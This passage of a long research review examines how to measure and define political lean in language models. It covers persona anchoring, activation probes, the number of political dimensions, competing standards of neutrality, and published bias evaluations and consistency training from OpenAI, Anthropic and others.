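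The remedy is to find the components from the lawmakers alone and place the default model afterwards, as the Swiss study did with its parliamentarians. Political differences may then be large enough to detect. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports that left, centre and right texts on globalisation and on the economy lined up roughly in order along the main direction of variation in two models. But lawmakers also differ in fame, sex and chamber, and any of these could account for more of the variation than politics does. Placing the default model afterwards also does not remove its assistant style, which will still shift the model's position if it overlaps with the political component.

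Researchers have made similar maps from model outputs. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) derived distances between Czech parties from the vote shares a model predicted for different kinds of voter. It converted the distances into a map and compared this with a map based on expert judgements, using Procrustes alignment, which shifts, rotates and resizes maps to fit each other. This allows a comparison of the maps' shapes, but it cannot show whether one map as a whole lies further left, because the alignment removes any overall shift.

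#### Personas as respondents

Unlike members of Congress, who each make their own decisions, 500 personas all come from one model. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) tested how well personas stand in for people. The study gave three families of models the profiles of 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil, and had the models choose between the same policy proposals as the adults. In the main comparisons, the personas' estimated positions varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as the people's.

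The left–right differences that remained came largely from the instructions. When the Chilean profiles left out where people placed themselves on the left–right scale, a classifier predicting their side from the personas' positions did no better than always guessing the more common side. The instructions could also reverse the scale. When the profiles gave Qwen3-32B only a number for a Chilean's position, the pattern of disagreement between its left and right personas correlated at −0.44 with the human pattern. Labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" raised the correlation to 0.41.

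These experiments used outputs, and activations may preserve more variety. But personas from one model will still share errors, so adding names increases precision much less than it seems to. If the errors of any two personas correlate at ρ, then n personas are worth about:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 personas and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10. A researcher can allow for this by estimating uncertainty from different models, statements and prompt wordings instead of counting personas. The honest margin of error will be much wider. Real voting scores can fix the personas' positions, which avoids having to estimate these from compressed data.

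### Anchoring the default model between personas

With fixed positions, personas can do what Ted Kennedy and Jesse Helms did for the Senate. Suppose the persona of a liberal lawmaker at −0.6 has a reading of 1.1, the persona of a conservative at 0.6 has a reading of 2.3, and the default model has a reading of 1.5. The default model's position is:

−0.6 + 1.2 × (1.5 − 1.1) / (2.3 − 1.1) = −0.2

The reading of 1.5 means nothing by itself, but on the personas' scale it is slightly left of centre.

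This assumes that the default model differs from the personas only in politics. If assistant style adds 0.3 to its reading, the political part is 1.2 and the position becomes −0.5. If style lowers the reading by 0.3, the political part is 1.8 and the position becomes 0.1, on the other side of zero. The readings of the two lawmakers and the default model are not enough to determine the effect of style.

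A better comparison would give the anchors the same style as the default model. The researcher could instruct the model to remain an AI assistant but hold liberal or conservative views. If raters placed the two assistants' text at −0.6 and 0.6, and the assistants' readings were 1.4 and 2.6, the default model's reading of 1.5 would again give −0.5, without a guess about style. The drawback is that an invented assistant has no voting record, so people have to rate its text.

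*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a closely related method for personality. The method measures traits such as extraversion from activations by comparing them with prompts for a positive, a negative and a neutral persona. In politics, the neutral persona would be a poor reference point, because any lean in the model's idea of neutrality would shift the zero point.

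Anchors also need checking because personas may be less extreme than the lawmakers they imitate. If raters placed the two lawmaker personas' text at −0.3 and 0.3, the default model's uncorrected position would be −0.1 instead of −0.2. The scale may also be curved. On a straight scale, a persona at 0 would have a reading of 1.7, halfway between those of the two lawmaker personas. If its reading were 1.4, a default model with a reading of 1.5 would be slightly to the right of centre.

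Curvature is plausible, because a role changes more than one number. Kozlowski and colleagues measured where 9,493 common words fell between "liberal" and "conservative" and between "good" and "bad". Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" in the liberal role, with a correlation of 0.75, while "conservative" correlated with "good" at 0.79 in the conservative role. A direction learned in one role may therefore mean something different in another. Using dozens of lawmakers as anchors would show whether the readings rise steadily with the lawmakers' voting scores.

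The researcher must also define the default model. The same two word scales were unrelated when Llama 3.1 8B had no system prompt (0.02), but weakly related when the prompt told it to be a helpful AI assistant (0.21). Lu and colleagues averaged over five versions of the default, one without a system prompt and four with prompts telling the model to behave normally.

### Comparing different models

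To test whether one model leans further left than another, an auditor now uses models as the rows and statements that all of them have processed as the columns. The statements serve as bridging items, like identical bills that the House and Senate both voted on.

Raw activations cannot go into this table because two models' activation spaces share no axes. Even when two models produce activation lists of the same length, the hundredth number in one has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other.

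One remedy is to learn a translation between two models' activations from texts that both have processed. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses such a translation to apply one model's probe to another model's activations. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that directions translated by a Procrustes rotation kept much of their steering effect. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), however, translated directions for changing the language of a reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others. A political direction could also transfer well or poorly.

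Translation can also erase the lean that the auditor wants to measure. If every political statement scores 0.2 further right in one model than in another, a translation fitted to those statements may treat the 0.2 as a difference in coordinates and remove it. Fitting the translation to non-political text reduces this risk but may make it less accurate on politics.

Comparing relationships inside each model avoids the need to translate between models. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does this for ordinary words by comparing tables of how similar each pair of words is. Kozlowski and colleagues did it for 33 pairs of opposites, such as soft–hard and collective–individual, in eight models. They measured how the relationships between these concepts changed from the liberal role to the conservative one. The changes correlated at 0.84 on average between models, which is strong evidence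 that the models represent the difference between the two sides similarly.

This shared picture does not show each model's default position. In Llama 3.1 8B with no role, "liberal" was barely closer to "good" than "conservative" was, yet the truth probes classified most liberal claims as true. An auditor would therefore call the model balanced using the word scales but liberal using the truth probes.

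The most promising way to compare lean across models is to anchor the readings within each model first and then compare the anchored positions. The consensus method of Meisels and colleagues could help, although they designed it for human politicians. It works from the distances that several maps share, so shifting, rotating or resizing a map doesn't affect the result. It also accepts points that appear in only one map. Each model could therefore contribute a map of the same lawmakers plus its own default position, and the shared lawmakers would make the default positions comparable.

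This approach assumes that the personas used as bridges hold the same positions in every model. If one model's Bernie Sanders persona is more moderate than another's, that difference can be mistaken for a difference between the models' defaults. Using many lawmakers and statements makes it possible to find bridges that are inconsistent with the rest, but it does not help if all of one model's personas are off in the same direction.

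### Settings that change the result

Parschan (2026), in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, ran 17 text-scaling methods under thousands of settings to test how much such results depend on the researcher's choices. Many of the methods find a scale but don't determine which end is left. Among the methods whose scores otherwise seemed least sensitive to their settings, between 19% and 53% of runs came out reversed. Principal components of activations have the same ambiguity. Parschan corrected the reversed runs by checking the order of two parties with known positions, which takes almost no extra work.

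Individual questions can be reversed too. In *What Societies Are Polarized About*, shared questions did not link every survey, and the Dutch and German election studies were reversed on a scale of social liberalism. The study corrected this by having language-model personas answer the questions to show which end of the scale each answer belonged to. An auditor could run the same check on political statements before fitting a factor model.

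Where Parschan's methods were sensitive, the results depended most on the underlying language model, the keywords that defined left and right, and the number of topics. With activations, the researcher must also choose a layer, a position in the text, a probe and the wording of each persona. Any of these choices could move the default model across the centre, so the researcher should repeat the analysis under many reasonable settings and report how often the model falls on each side. If it is left of centre in 95 of 100 runs, at least the direction of the lean is stable, but if it is left of centre in only 55, the side it falls on depends largely on the settings.

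## Is one left-right dimension enough?

A single left–right score describes the votes of members of the US Congress fairly well, but the opinions of ordinary voters much less well. It is unclear whether a language model's politics are more like those of members of Congress or ordinary voters. Training probes on DW-NOMINATE can't resolve this, because the probes would find a single direction however many dimensions the model's politics had.

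### One set of labels, one direction

Ridge regression fitted to one score per lawmaker returns one direction, even if the language model represents economic and social policy separately. High accuracy in predicting those scores therefore does not show that the model represents politics along only one dimension.

Members of Congress are also poor material for separating the two kinds of policy, because those who are conservative on one are usually conservative on the other. Suppose every lawmaker's economic position e and social position s are identical, and both equal the lawmaker's voting score. Two quite different probes then predict the score perfectly:

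reading = 0.8e + 0.2s

reading = 0.2e + 0.8s

With a small penalty, ridge regression gives more weight to whichever position the activations encode more strongly. A signal twice as large gets four times the weight, which gives the 0.8 and 0.2 above. If a default model's text is slightly conservative on economics (0.25) and liberal on social policy (−0.5), the probe that gives more weight to economics reads 0.1 and the other reads −0.35. The probes therefore place the model on opposite sides, even though their readings match for every lawmaker.

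### Legislators and voters

A single dimension fits the recent US Congress well, but a second dimension matters more in the European Parliament than in Congress. *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament* (Hix, Noury and Roland, 2005) applied NOMINATE to over 12,000 roll calls from 1979 to 2001. One dimension correctly classified more than 80% of members' decisions, and a second added between two and five percentage points, more than a second dimension added in Congress.

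Scaling produces dimensions without labels, so Hix and colleagues compared members' positions with their parties' manifestos. The main dimension matched left and right. The second partly matched support for European integration, but it also separated parties in government from parties in opposition. A researcher who looked only at the map might have labeled the second dimension "Europe" and missed its link to being in government or opposition.

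The relative importance of the dimensions can change too. Cheysson and Fraccaroli, in *Changing Voting Dimensions in the European Parliament, 2004-2021*, find that the divide over European integration became more important than the left–right divide after the euro crisis, and not only in votes about the crisis. The probing study of the European Parliament described earlier used left–right scores from 1999–2004, so it could not have detected a separate direction for views on European integration.

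A senator's vote on taxes is a good guide to their vote on guns, but ordinary voters' opinions on different issues correlate only weakly. A voter with a score in the middle may therefore want moderate policies, or strongly liberal policies on some issues and strongly conservative ones on others.

### Are voters in the middle really moderate?

Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that many people who look moderate on a left-right scale are not. Most surveys offer two answers to each question, which hides how far a person would go. Broockman's surveys offered seven concrete policies on each of 12 issues. Option 3 was the typical Democratic position, option 5 the typical Republican one, and option 4 a policy in between. The options at each end went beyond what most politicians in either party support. On a typical issue, about 30% of people chose one of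 the two most left-wing options. Yet hardly anyone's average across the issues was that far left, because the same people chose conservative options on other issues.

A single left-right score can make a representative look more extreme than a district's voters even when each of the representative's votes has majority support. Suppose a district has five voters and five issues, and each voter is liberal on three issues and conservative on two. If the conservative answers are spread evenly across the issues, three of the five voters take the liberal side on every issue. A representative who always votes liberal then has majority support each time. But if the score is the share of liberal positions, the representative scores 1 and every voter scores 0.6.

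Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, reached a different conclusion. They sorted 285,485 survey respondents into three groups according to which equation best predicted their answers:

| Group | Probability of answering yes | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional | Λ(β(x − α)), where x is the person's position | 72.8% |
| Idiosyncratic | λ, a rate that differs between questions but not between people | 20.7% |
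| Inattentive | 1/2 | 6.5% |

The article treats people in the middle of the one-dimensional group as genuine centrists, and some of its checks support this. In one survey, these people were the most likely to reject both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour. They also took unpopular positions less often than liberals and conservatives did on questions that Fowler and colleagues had not used to sort respondents.

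Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *"Moderates"*, show that the sorting favours the one-dimensional group. That group can hold people anywhere along a line, while everyone in the idiosyncratic group must share one λ per question. People who are liberal on economics and conservative on abortion therefore can't be in the idiosyncratic group together with people who hold the opposite views. The model puts one of these sets in the idiosyncratic group and most of the other in the middle of the line.

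The test used 15,000 simulated people who answered 75 questions in 15 policy areas. A third of the views in each group were moderate.

| How the simulated people formed their views | Sorted as one-dimensional | Sorted as moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Separately in each policy area | 75% | 44% |
| Half from a general ideology | 88% | 24% |
| Entirely from a general ideology | 94% | 18% |

The people with no general ideology were the most likely to be labelled moderates. Broockman and Lauderdale also simulated data in which a single process produced everyone's answers, with the same correlations between questions as in the real surveys. The method still classified about the same share of people as one-dimensional, so 72.8% is not a reliable count of them. In standard factor analysis, one dimension accounts for only about 30% of the variation in expressed opinions.

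This criticism applies less to the minimum wage result, because two questions about one issue can show that a person wants something in between, though only 770 people answered both. On the typical issue in Broockman's surveys, 18% of people supported a policy between the two parties' positions. People with middling scores were no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives. Some people do hold centrist views, but a middling score is weak evidence that a person holds them.

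### Models with the same average

Language models present the same difficulty. In the table, positions run from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative):

| Issue | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Immigration | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Abortion | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Policing | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Average | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A and B are on opposite sides of every issue, with an average gap of 1.2, and only C is close to the centre on all of them. An audit that reported only the averages would show the three models as identical. The study of 43 models found some offsetting of this kind, such as survey answers that were liberal on immigration and conservative on policing.

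Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking people several graded questions about each issue and repeating them over time. This is expensive with voters but cheap with a language model. They separate a person's stable views from noise with the equation:

answer = β(x − α) + ν + ε

The first term is the answer predicted by the person's overall position. ν is a stable departure from it on one issue, and ε is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. For a language model, different wordings of the prompt can replace different occasions. Suppose a model's overall position predicts a reading of −0.3 on policing, but ten wordings give an average of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√10, or about 0.06, so the gap of 0.7 is far too large to be noise, and the model has a position on policing that its overall score doesn't show.

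### Four dimensions inside models

Hu and colleagues looked for several political dimensions in activations. They took four from 8values, an online political quiz:

| Dimension | Left | Right | Some of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
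| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

For each dimension, they ran GPT-4o's left- and right-leaning statements through eight open models and used three methods to learn a direction at every layer. The first subtracts the average activation for right-leaning statements from the average for left-leaning ones. The second pairs opposing statements on the same news story and takes the first principal component of the differences between their activations. The third is a linear probe. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new statements from the same collection, the probes' best accuracy averaged between 92% and 96%, depending on the model, compared with 64% to 92% for the difference in averages and 50% to 84% for the principal component.

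In all eight models, the probes were least accurate on the civil dimension, at 85% to 92%. This may be partly because liberty is labeled as left-wing. Gun rights are a cause of the American right, so a request for a left-leaning, pro-liberty statement about guns has conflicting requirements.

The dimensions also overlapped unexpectedly. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, pro-market statements (counted as right-leaning) were mixed with pro-liberty statements (counted as left-leaning). At layer 8, the principal-component directions for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By layer 28, the similarity was −0.17. Hu and colleagues interpret the early overlap as a confusion of left and right that deeper layers resolve.

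The overlap between economic equality and civil authority may reflect a real political connection, since supporting free markets and supporting civil liberties both involve opposing state control, and libertarians do both. The overlap could also come from vocabulary, because "regulation" is on the list of concepts for both. The figure of 0.85 comes from the least accurate of the three methods, at a depth where the two sides' statements were still hard to tell apart.

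The researchers supplied four sets of labels, so finding four directions doesn't establish that the models have four political dimensions. The angles between the directions are better evidence, because four sets of labels for the same thing would produce nearly parallel directions. But statements about taxes and statements about religion use different words, which could separate the directions even if both reflected a general left–right dimension. A more direct test is to use the economic probe to classify statements about religion. Hu and colleagues tested each probe on outside statements, both from its own dimension and from all four together, and report that accuracy stayed high. To the extent that this holds across dimensions, the models also have a general left–right component.

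Steering is another way to test this. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, the model gave both sides. It challenged the idea when steered left and called inheritance "a fantastic way to pass on assets" when steered right. Steering slightly harder to the right produced gibberish. When they asked about higher taxes on the rich, steering right moved the predictions of intermediate layers towards "negative", but the last two layers replaced this with "subject", which can begin a refusal to give an opinion on a subjective question. Some answers, including ones about healthcare, were hard to change by steering.

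Inheritance and taxes are both economic questions, so these examples do not show whether the directions have separate effects. A researcher could test this by pushing a model along the economic direction and checking its answers on abortion. If those answers moved as much as its answers on taxes, separate scores for the two directions would have little practical meaning.

### Two axes for European motions

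Votes on parliamentary motions can place models on two dimensions without relying on GPT-4o to define left and right. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The models saw only the part of each motion that proposes an action, not the persuasive introduction.

The axes came from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10. One axis runs from the economic left to the economic right, and the other from green, alternative and libertarian values to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. The study found weighted sums of the parties' votes that matched these ratings, then applied the same weights to the models' votes. When it left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from the others, the predictions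 explained 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings. That is a good result, though each map is based on at most 15 parties.

In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics, in the same range as progressive parties such as D66 and GroenLinks-PvdA. On the cultural axis, those parties score 1 to 2, but the models scored 5 to 6, closer to the Christian Democrats. The economic axis alone would have placed the models among the progressives. The paper concludes that models hold liberal-progressive cultural values across countries. That conclusion fits the Dutch results much less well than the Norwegian ones, where the models were close to the progressive parties.

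Yet the Dutch models' votes matched those of left-wing and progressive parties most often. A model's votes can match the left's more often than any other group's and still be too mixed to place it near the left on the map. As with the mock votes in Congress, the mixture could come from moderation or from guessing. Most of the models were small or old, including Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

On the Spanish map, the models fell along a diagonal line, so one number is enough to locate each model even though the map has two axes. The ten Spanish parties' economic and cultural positions may be so closely correlated that the map could hardly separate them. Or the models may have differed mainly in something non-political, such as how readily they vote for any motion.

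The study also found that models can respond to who proposes a policy as well as to the policy itself, which neither axis captures. It added a party's name to each motion and used an index to measure the change in support. If a model backed 60 of 100 anonymous motions but only 45 of them under the name of the far-right PVV, the index would be −15%. Most models became less supportive when the named party was on the right, and the effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries.

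### How many dimensions should an auditor use?

Adding a dimension always improves the fit to the data used for estimation, because it gives the fitted model more freedom. Suppose an auditor has a table of readings, with personas as rows and statements as columns. To check whether the improvement is real, the auditor can hide some of the cells, fit one, two and three dimensions to the rest, and predict the hidden readings. If the average errors are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.16, two dimensions are enough, and the third has only fitted noise. The auditor should hide all versions of a reworded statement together, because otherwise one version could be predicted from another.

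As another check, the auditor shuffles each column separately, which keeps the readings for each statement but breaks the links between statements, and then recomputes the principal components. A dimension counts only if it explains more of the variation than the corresponding component does in nearly all the shuffled tables. This check is useful because chance alone can make a component look meaningful. With 20 unrelated statements, each would account for 5% of the variation, but the largest component explains about 10% with 100 personas and about 6% with 2,000.

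Even that threshold is too low if the personas come from one model and share its errors. Using it is still more objective than judging by eye where a chart of the components levels off, which is how Cheysson and Fraccaroli chose two dimensions.

A dimension should also reappear when the auditor rewords the statements and instructions. Two-dimensional maps can rotate from one run to the next, so the auditor has to line them up before comparing them. In the motions study, smaller models sometimes changed their votes when the prompt changed, but the overall pattern on the two axes stayed the same. The auditor can also remove all the statements on one issue at a time. If the second dimension disappears when the immigration statements are removed, it was measuring a position on immigration.

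The answer also depends on whose differences are measured. Personas of members of Congress will probably produce one strong dimension, because the members differ mainly along one. The default model may not follow that pattern. After placing it on the members' scale, the auditor should compare its reading on each issue with the one its position predicts. Large, stable gaps mean that the scale does not describe the model, even if it suits members of Congress.

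### What a single number hides

A single score can lead a developer to make a model worse. Suppose a model is at 0 on economics and −0.6 on social policy, for an average of −0.3. If the developer shifts both scores 0.3 to the right, the average becomes zero, but the model's economic answers move from the centre to a conservative 0.3, and its social policy answers are still at −0.3.

A single score can also hide changes between versions. If an update moves a model 0.4 to the left on immigration and 0.4 to the right on taxes, the equally weighted average of the two stays the same, even though users will get different answers on both subjects.

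Splitting a fixed set of statements among more dimensions makes each score less precise. If readings vary between statements with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 60 statements has a standard error of about 0.06. Dividing the statements among four dimensions leaves 15 for each and doubles the error to about 0.13. A lean of 0.2 would then be clear in the overall score but uncertain in any one dimension. To measure each dimension as precisely as the overall score, an auditor would need about four times as many statements.

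## What should count as politically neutral?

Whether a model is politically neutral depends on the standard, and people who call for neutral AI have at least six different standards in mind. An auditor could therefore measure a model's position on every issue precisely and still not know whether to call it neutral. A single answer from the model can meet some of these standards and fail others. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have each adopted a different mix of them.

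### The midpoint and the median voter

One standard for neutrality is the midpoint between the average Democrat and the average Republican on some scale. An auditor can calculate it from votes or survey answers without deciding which party is right. But one party can shift the midpoint by changing its positions. If Democrats are at −0.4 and Republicans are at 0.4, the midpoint is 0. If Republicans then move to 0.8, the midpoint becomes 0.2, and a model still at 0 counts as left-leaning. The auditor could keep using the midpoint from an earlier year, but would have to explain why that year's midpoint was neutral.

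One standard of neutrality is the position of the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side. A party can move this position only by persuading voters. The standard also has a democratic justification. If voters differ along one line and prefer policies closer to their own position, no other policy can defeat the median voter's favourite in a majority vote. But majorities can be wrong. In the 1950s most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, and a model fixed at the median would have expressed the same view. A defender could reply that public opinion should decide which subjects matter most, not the content of the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) similarly suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by current public opinion.

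### Equal treatment and silence

Neutrality can mean treating mirrored requests equally. A tester asks for one essay in favour of a policy and another against it, then checks whether the model put the same effort into both. This test doesn't require locating the centre of a political scale.

Equal treatment works badly as a standard when two requests have the same form but the evidence strongly favors one side. A model asked to argue that human activity is warming the climate can draw on most of climate science. It could make the opposite essay look equally well supported only by inventing or exaggerating evidence. A tester can compare the model's willingness to help instead of the strength of the two cases, but someone still has to judge how strong the weaker case could honestly be. A test of equal treatment can also miss a default lean, which may appear only when the question takes no side.

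A model could count as neutral if it gives no opinion of its own and recommends neither side. The argument for this standard is that people should make up their own minds, without pressure from a company whose chatbot talks to millions of voters. But Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, and that a refusal to answer could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Stating a fact can also look like an endorsement. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may think the model approves of that figure.

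Political neutrality usually means withholding opinions but not information. One of the character traits Anthropic has used in training is to give answers that nobody could use to identify the model as conservative or liberal.

### Both sides and the evidence

A model meets the standard of fair presentation if it describes every serious view in terms its supporters would accept. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, following the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people in a free society will always have conflicting but reasonable views. Fair presentation gives the user more information than silence does.

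Deciding which views are serious is difficult, and Rawls left "reasonable" vague. In one experiment, Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions and looked for direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. Whether that was false balance or proper restraint depends on whether opposition to a right in the Declaration is a serious view. A developer has to make this judgement, but it can publish its rule for including views so that critics can dispute the rule.

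Fidelity to evidence requires the model to state each factual claim with the confidence the evidence supports, whichever side the claim helps. People often ask political questions to learn something, and an answer that hedges a well-established fact to look balanced misleads them. Fisher and colleagues concede that pursuing neutrality can mean including worse information if one side's sources are less reliable.

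Many political questions mix facts with values, though. Evidence might show how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate and how many workers it would lift out of poverty, but not how to weigh one against the other. The standard can cover only the factual part. People will also disagree about who should judge the evidence, particularly if a government does it.

### Two answers under six standards

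These standards can diverge widely, as completions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show. When Tam prompted the model with "Abortion access in America should be", its output described the topic as complex and sensitive, then began listing arguments for and against. For the prompt "Medicare for All would", the output described a reform that would provide "universal healthcare coverage to all citizens".

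| Standard | Abortion | Medicare for All |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between parties | Neutral if the two lists are equally strong | Slightly left, since it opens with the benefit supporters stress |
| Median voter | To the right, since most Americans want abortion legal in most cases | Unclear, since support in polls depends on the wording |
| Mirrored requests | Unknown without the answer to an opposite prompt | Unknown for the same reason |
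| No position | Neutral | Neutral |
| Fair presentation | Neutral if both sides would accept their own list | Not neutral unless the answer goes on to the objections |
| Fidelity to evidence | Applies to little of the dispute, which is mainly moral | Inaccurate, since the main bills cover residents, not only citizens |

The error about citizens is small, but it bears on a partisan question: whether public insurance should cover immigrants. A test that checked only for opinions would miss the error.

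Tam's prompts also included "Evolution by natural selection is". An answer that listed arguments on both sides would look balanced under several of these standards but would misrepresent biology. A developer could reasonably want a model to list arguments on abortion but answer directly on evolution, and would then need to choose a standard for each kind of question.

### Is full neutrality possible?

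Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible. In their view, neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject, and there is no neutral point between left and right because moderate views are political positions too. No one can fully check whether a model is neutral, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Training data and human ratings also contain biases, and because a model's answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer to a particular user.

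Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure (how people reach a decision), of aim (whether they intend to favour one view) and of effect (which view gains from the result). According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls thought that nobody could satisfy all three and that neutrality of effect was impossible, because institutions inevitably influence what people believe.

These arguments establish that no model can be neutral in every sense at once, but they are more convincing against some standards of neutrality than others. The point about moderates counts against treating the midpoint or the median voter as neutral, but not against comparing two mirrored essays, which does not require a claim about where the neutral point is. The argument that silence helps the stronger side assumes that neutrality should be judged by effects. Fisher and colleagues allow that one kind of neutrality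 may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. It requires only that a rule be justified without assuming that one view of the good life is better than others.

Their answer to the problem comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Technique | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
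| Refusal | No answer | Withholds useful information |
| Avoidance | A related answer that sidesteps the question | Can confuse, or imply approval of the facts it mentions |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
| Output transparency | A one-sided answer with a label | The answer can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whoever asks | No personal advice |
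| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own leaning | Reinforces existing views |
| System transparency | Documentation of the model's leanings | Disclosure leaves the leanings in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and most models now lean the same way |

For system transparency, they suggest a "political nutrition label" that would report economic and social leanings separately instead of giving a single score.

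Degrees of neutrality make sense only if it is clear which standard a model is approaching, and some of these techniques move models in opposite directions. The Princeton study found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, which is a fault under uniform neutrality but the intended result under reflective neutrality. A developer can therefore approximate a particular standard, but calling a model "more neutral" means little until the developer names that standard.

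The experiment by Fisher and colleagues has the same limitation, since they chose the desired response for each type of question. For questions about political opinions, they wanted several viewpoints or a labelled opinion. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without a label in 20.8% of its answers and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 8.1%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and two people who checked a sample agreed with its classifications 75% of the time.

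### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), from October of that year, defines bias by five kinds of behaviour:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several views are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

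This combines fair presentation with a ban on volunteering opinions. It also counts an unjustified refusal as bias, so a model can't pass simply by refusing to answer.

The test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, for example, a neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models tested, so its lower score could come partly from grading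 its own style of answer.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is higher. If 3.5% of responses are political, the share Aldahoul and colleagues found for conversations, that rate is less than about 0.3%. This is still very low, and hard to reconcile with the Washington Post's result for the later GPT-5.5, which gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Post asked only contested questions, but the two tests must also differ in what they count as bias.

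In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to defend Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A model fails on even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic scored refusals and acknowledgment of the opposing view separately, so a model can count as even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, but in only 46% of cases.

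Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance when most pairs pass. If two graders each independently passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) and others without. Anthropic acknowledges that these prompts can make a considerable difference and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

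### Training for consistency

Mirrored requests can be used to train models as well as test them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and criticized only particular laws and movements. When given the same request about Christianity, it produced a ten-point list of harms.

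Someone who judges neutrality by its effects might defend the difference, because Muslims are a small minority in the United States and hostile text could do them more harm. Phan and colleagues treat it as bias whatever the reason. Whether a difference counts as bias therefore depends heavily on which subjects are treated as equivalent.

Sentiment consistency compares the tone and framing of the two answers, and helpfulness consistency rates how fully the model engages. Using both helps catch models that do well on only one, either by hedging everything, which gets a good score for sentiment, or by enthusiastically adopting whatever slant the prompt invites, which gets a good score for helpfulness.

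The helpfulness measure doesn't quite fit its name, though, because it captures general helpfulness rather than consistency between the two sides. A judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and the score is the average. If those ratings count as 0, 1 and 2, a model that helps the left fully and refuses the right averages 1, the same as a model that partly helps both. To measure consistency, a tester would have to compare the two ratings within each pair.

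For training, Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, an open model, with about 500 prompts for each goal. On the sentiment prompts the reward was:

reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the two terms are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer receives no reward if it is unhelpful. Training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 47.4% on consistency and 87.6% on helpfulness. Training also made the values Qwen implicitly placed on the lives of different racial groups more equal, although that was not its target, so the model seems to have learned more than a way of answering the training prompts.

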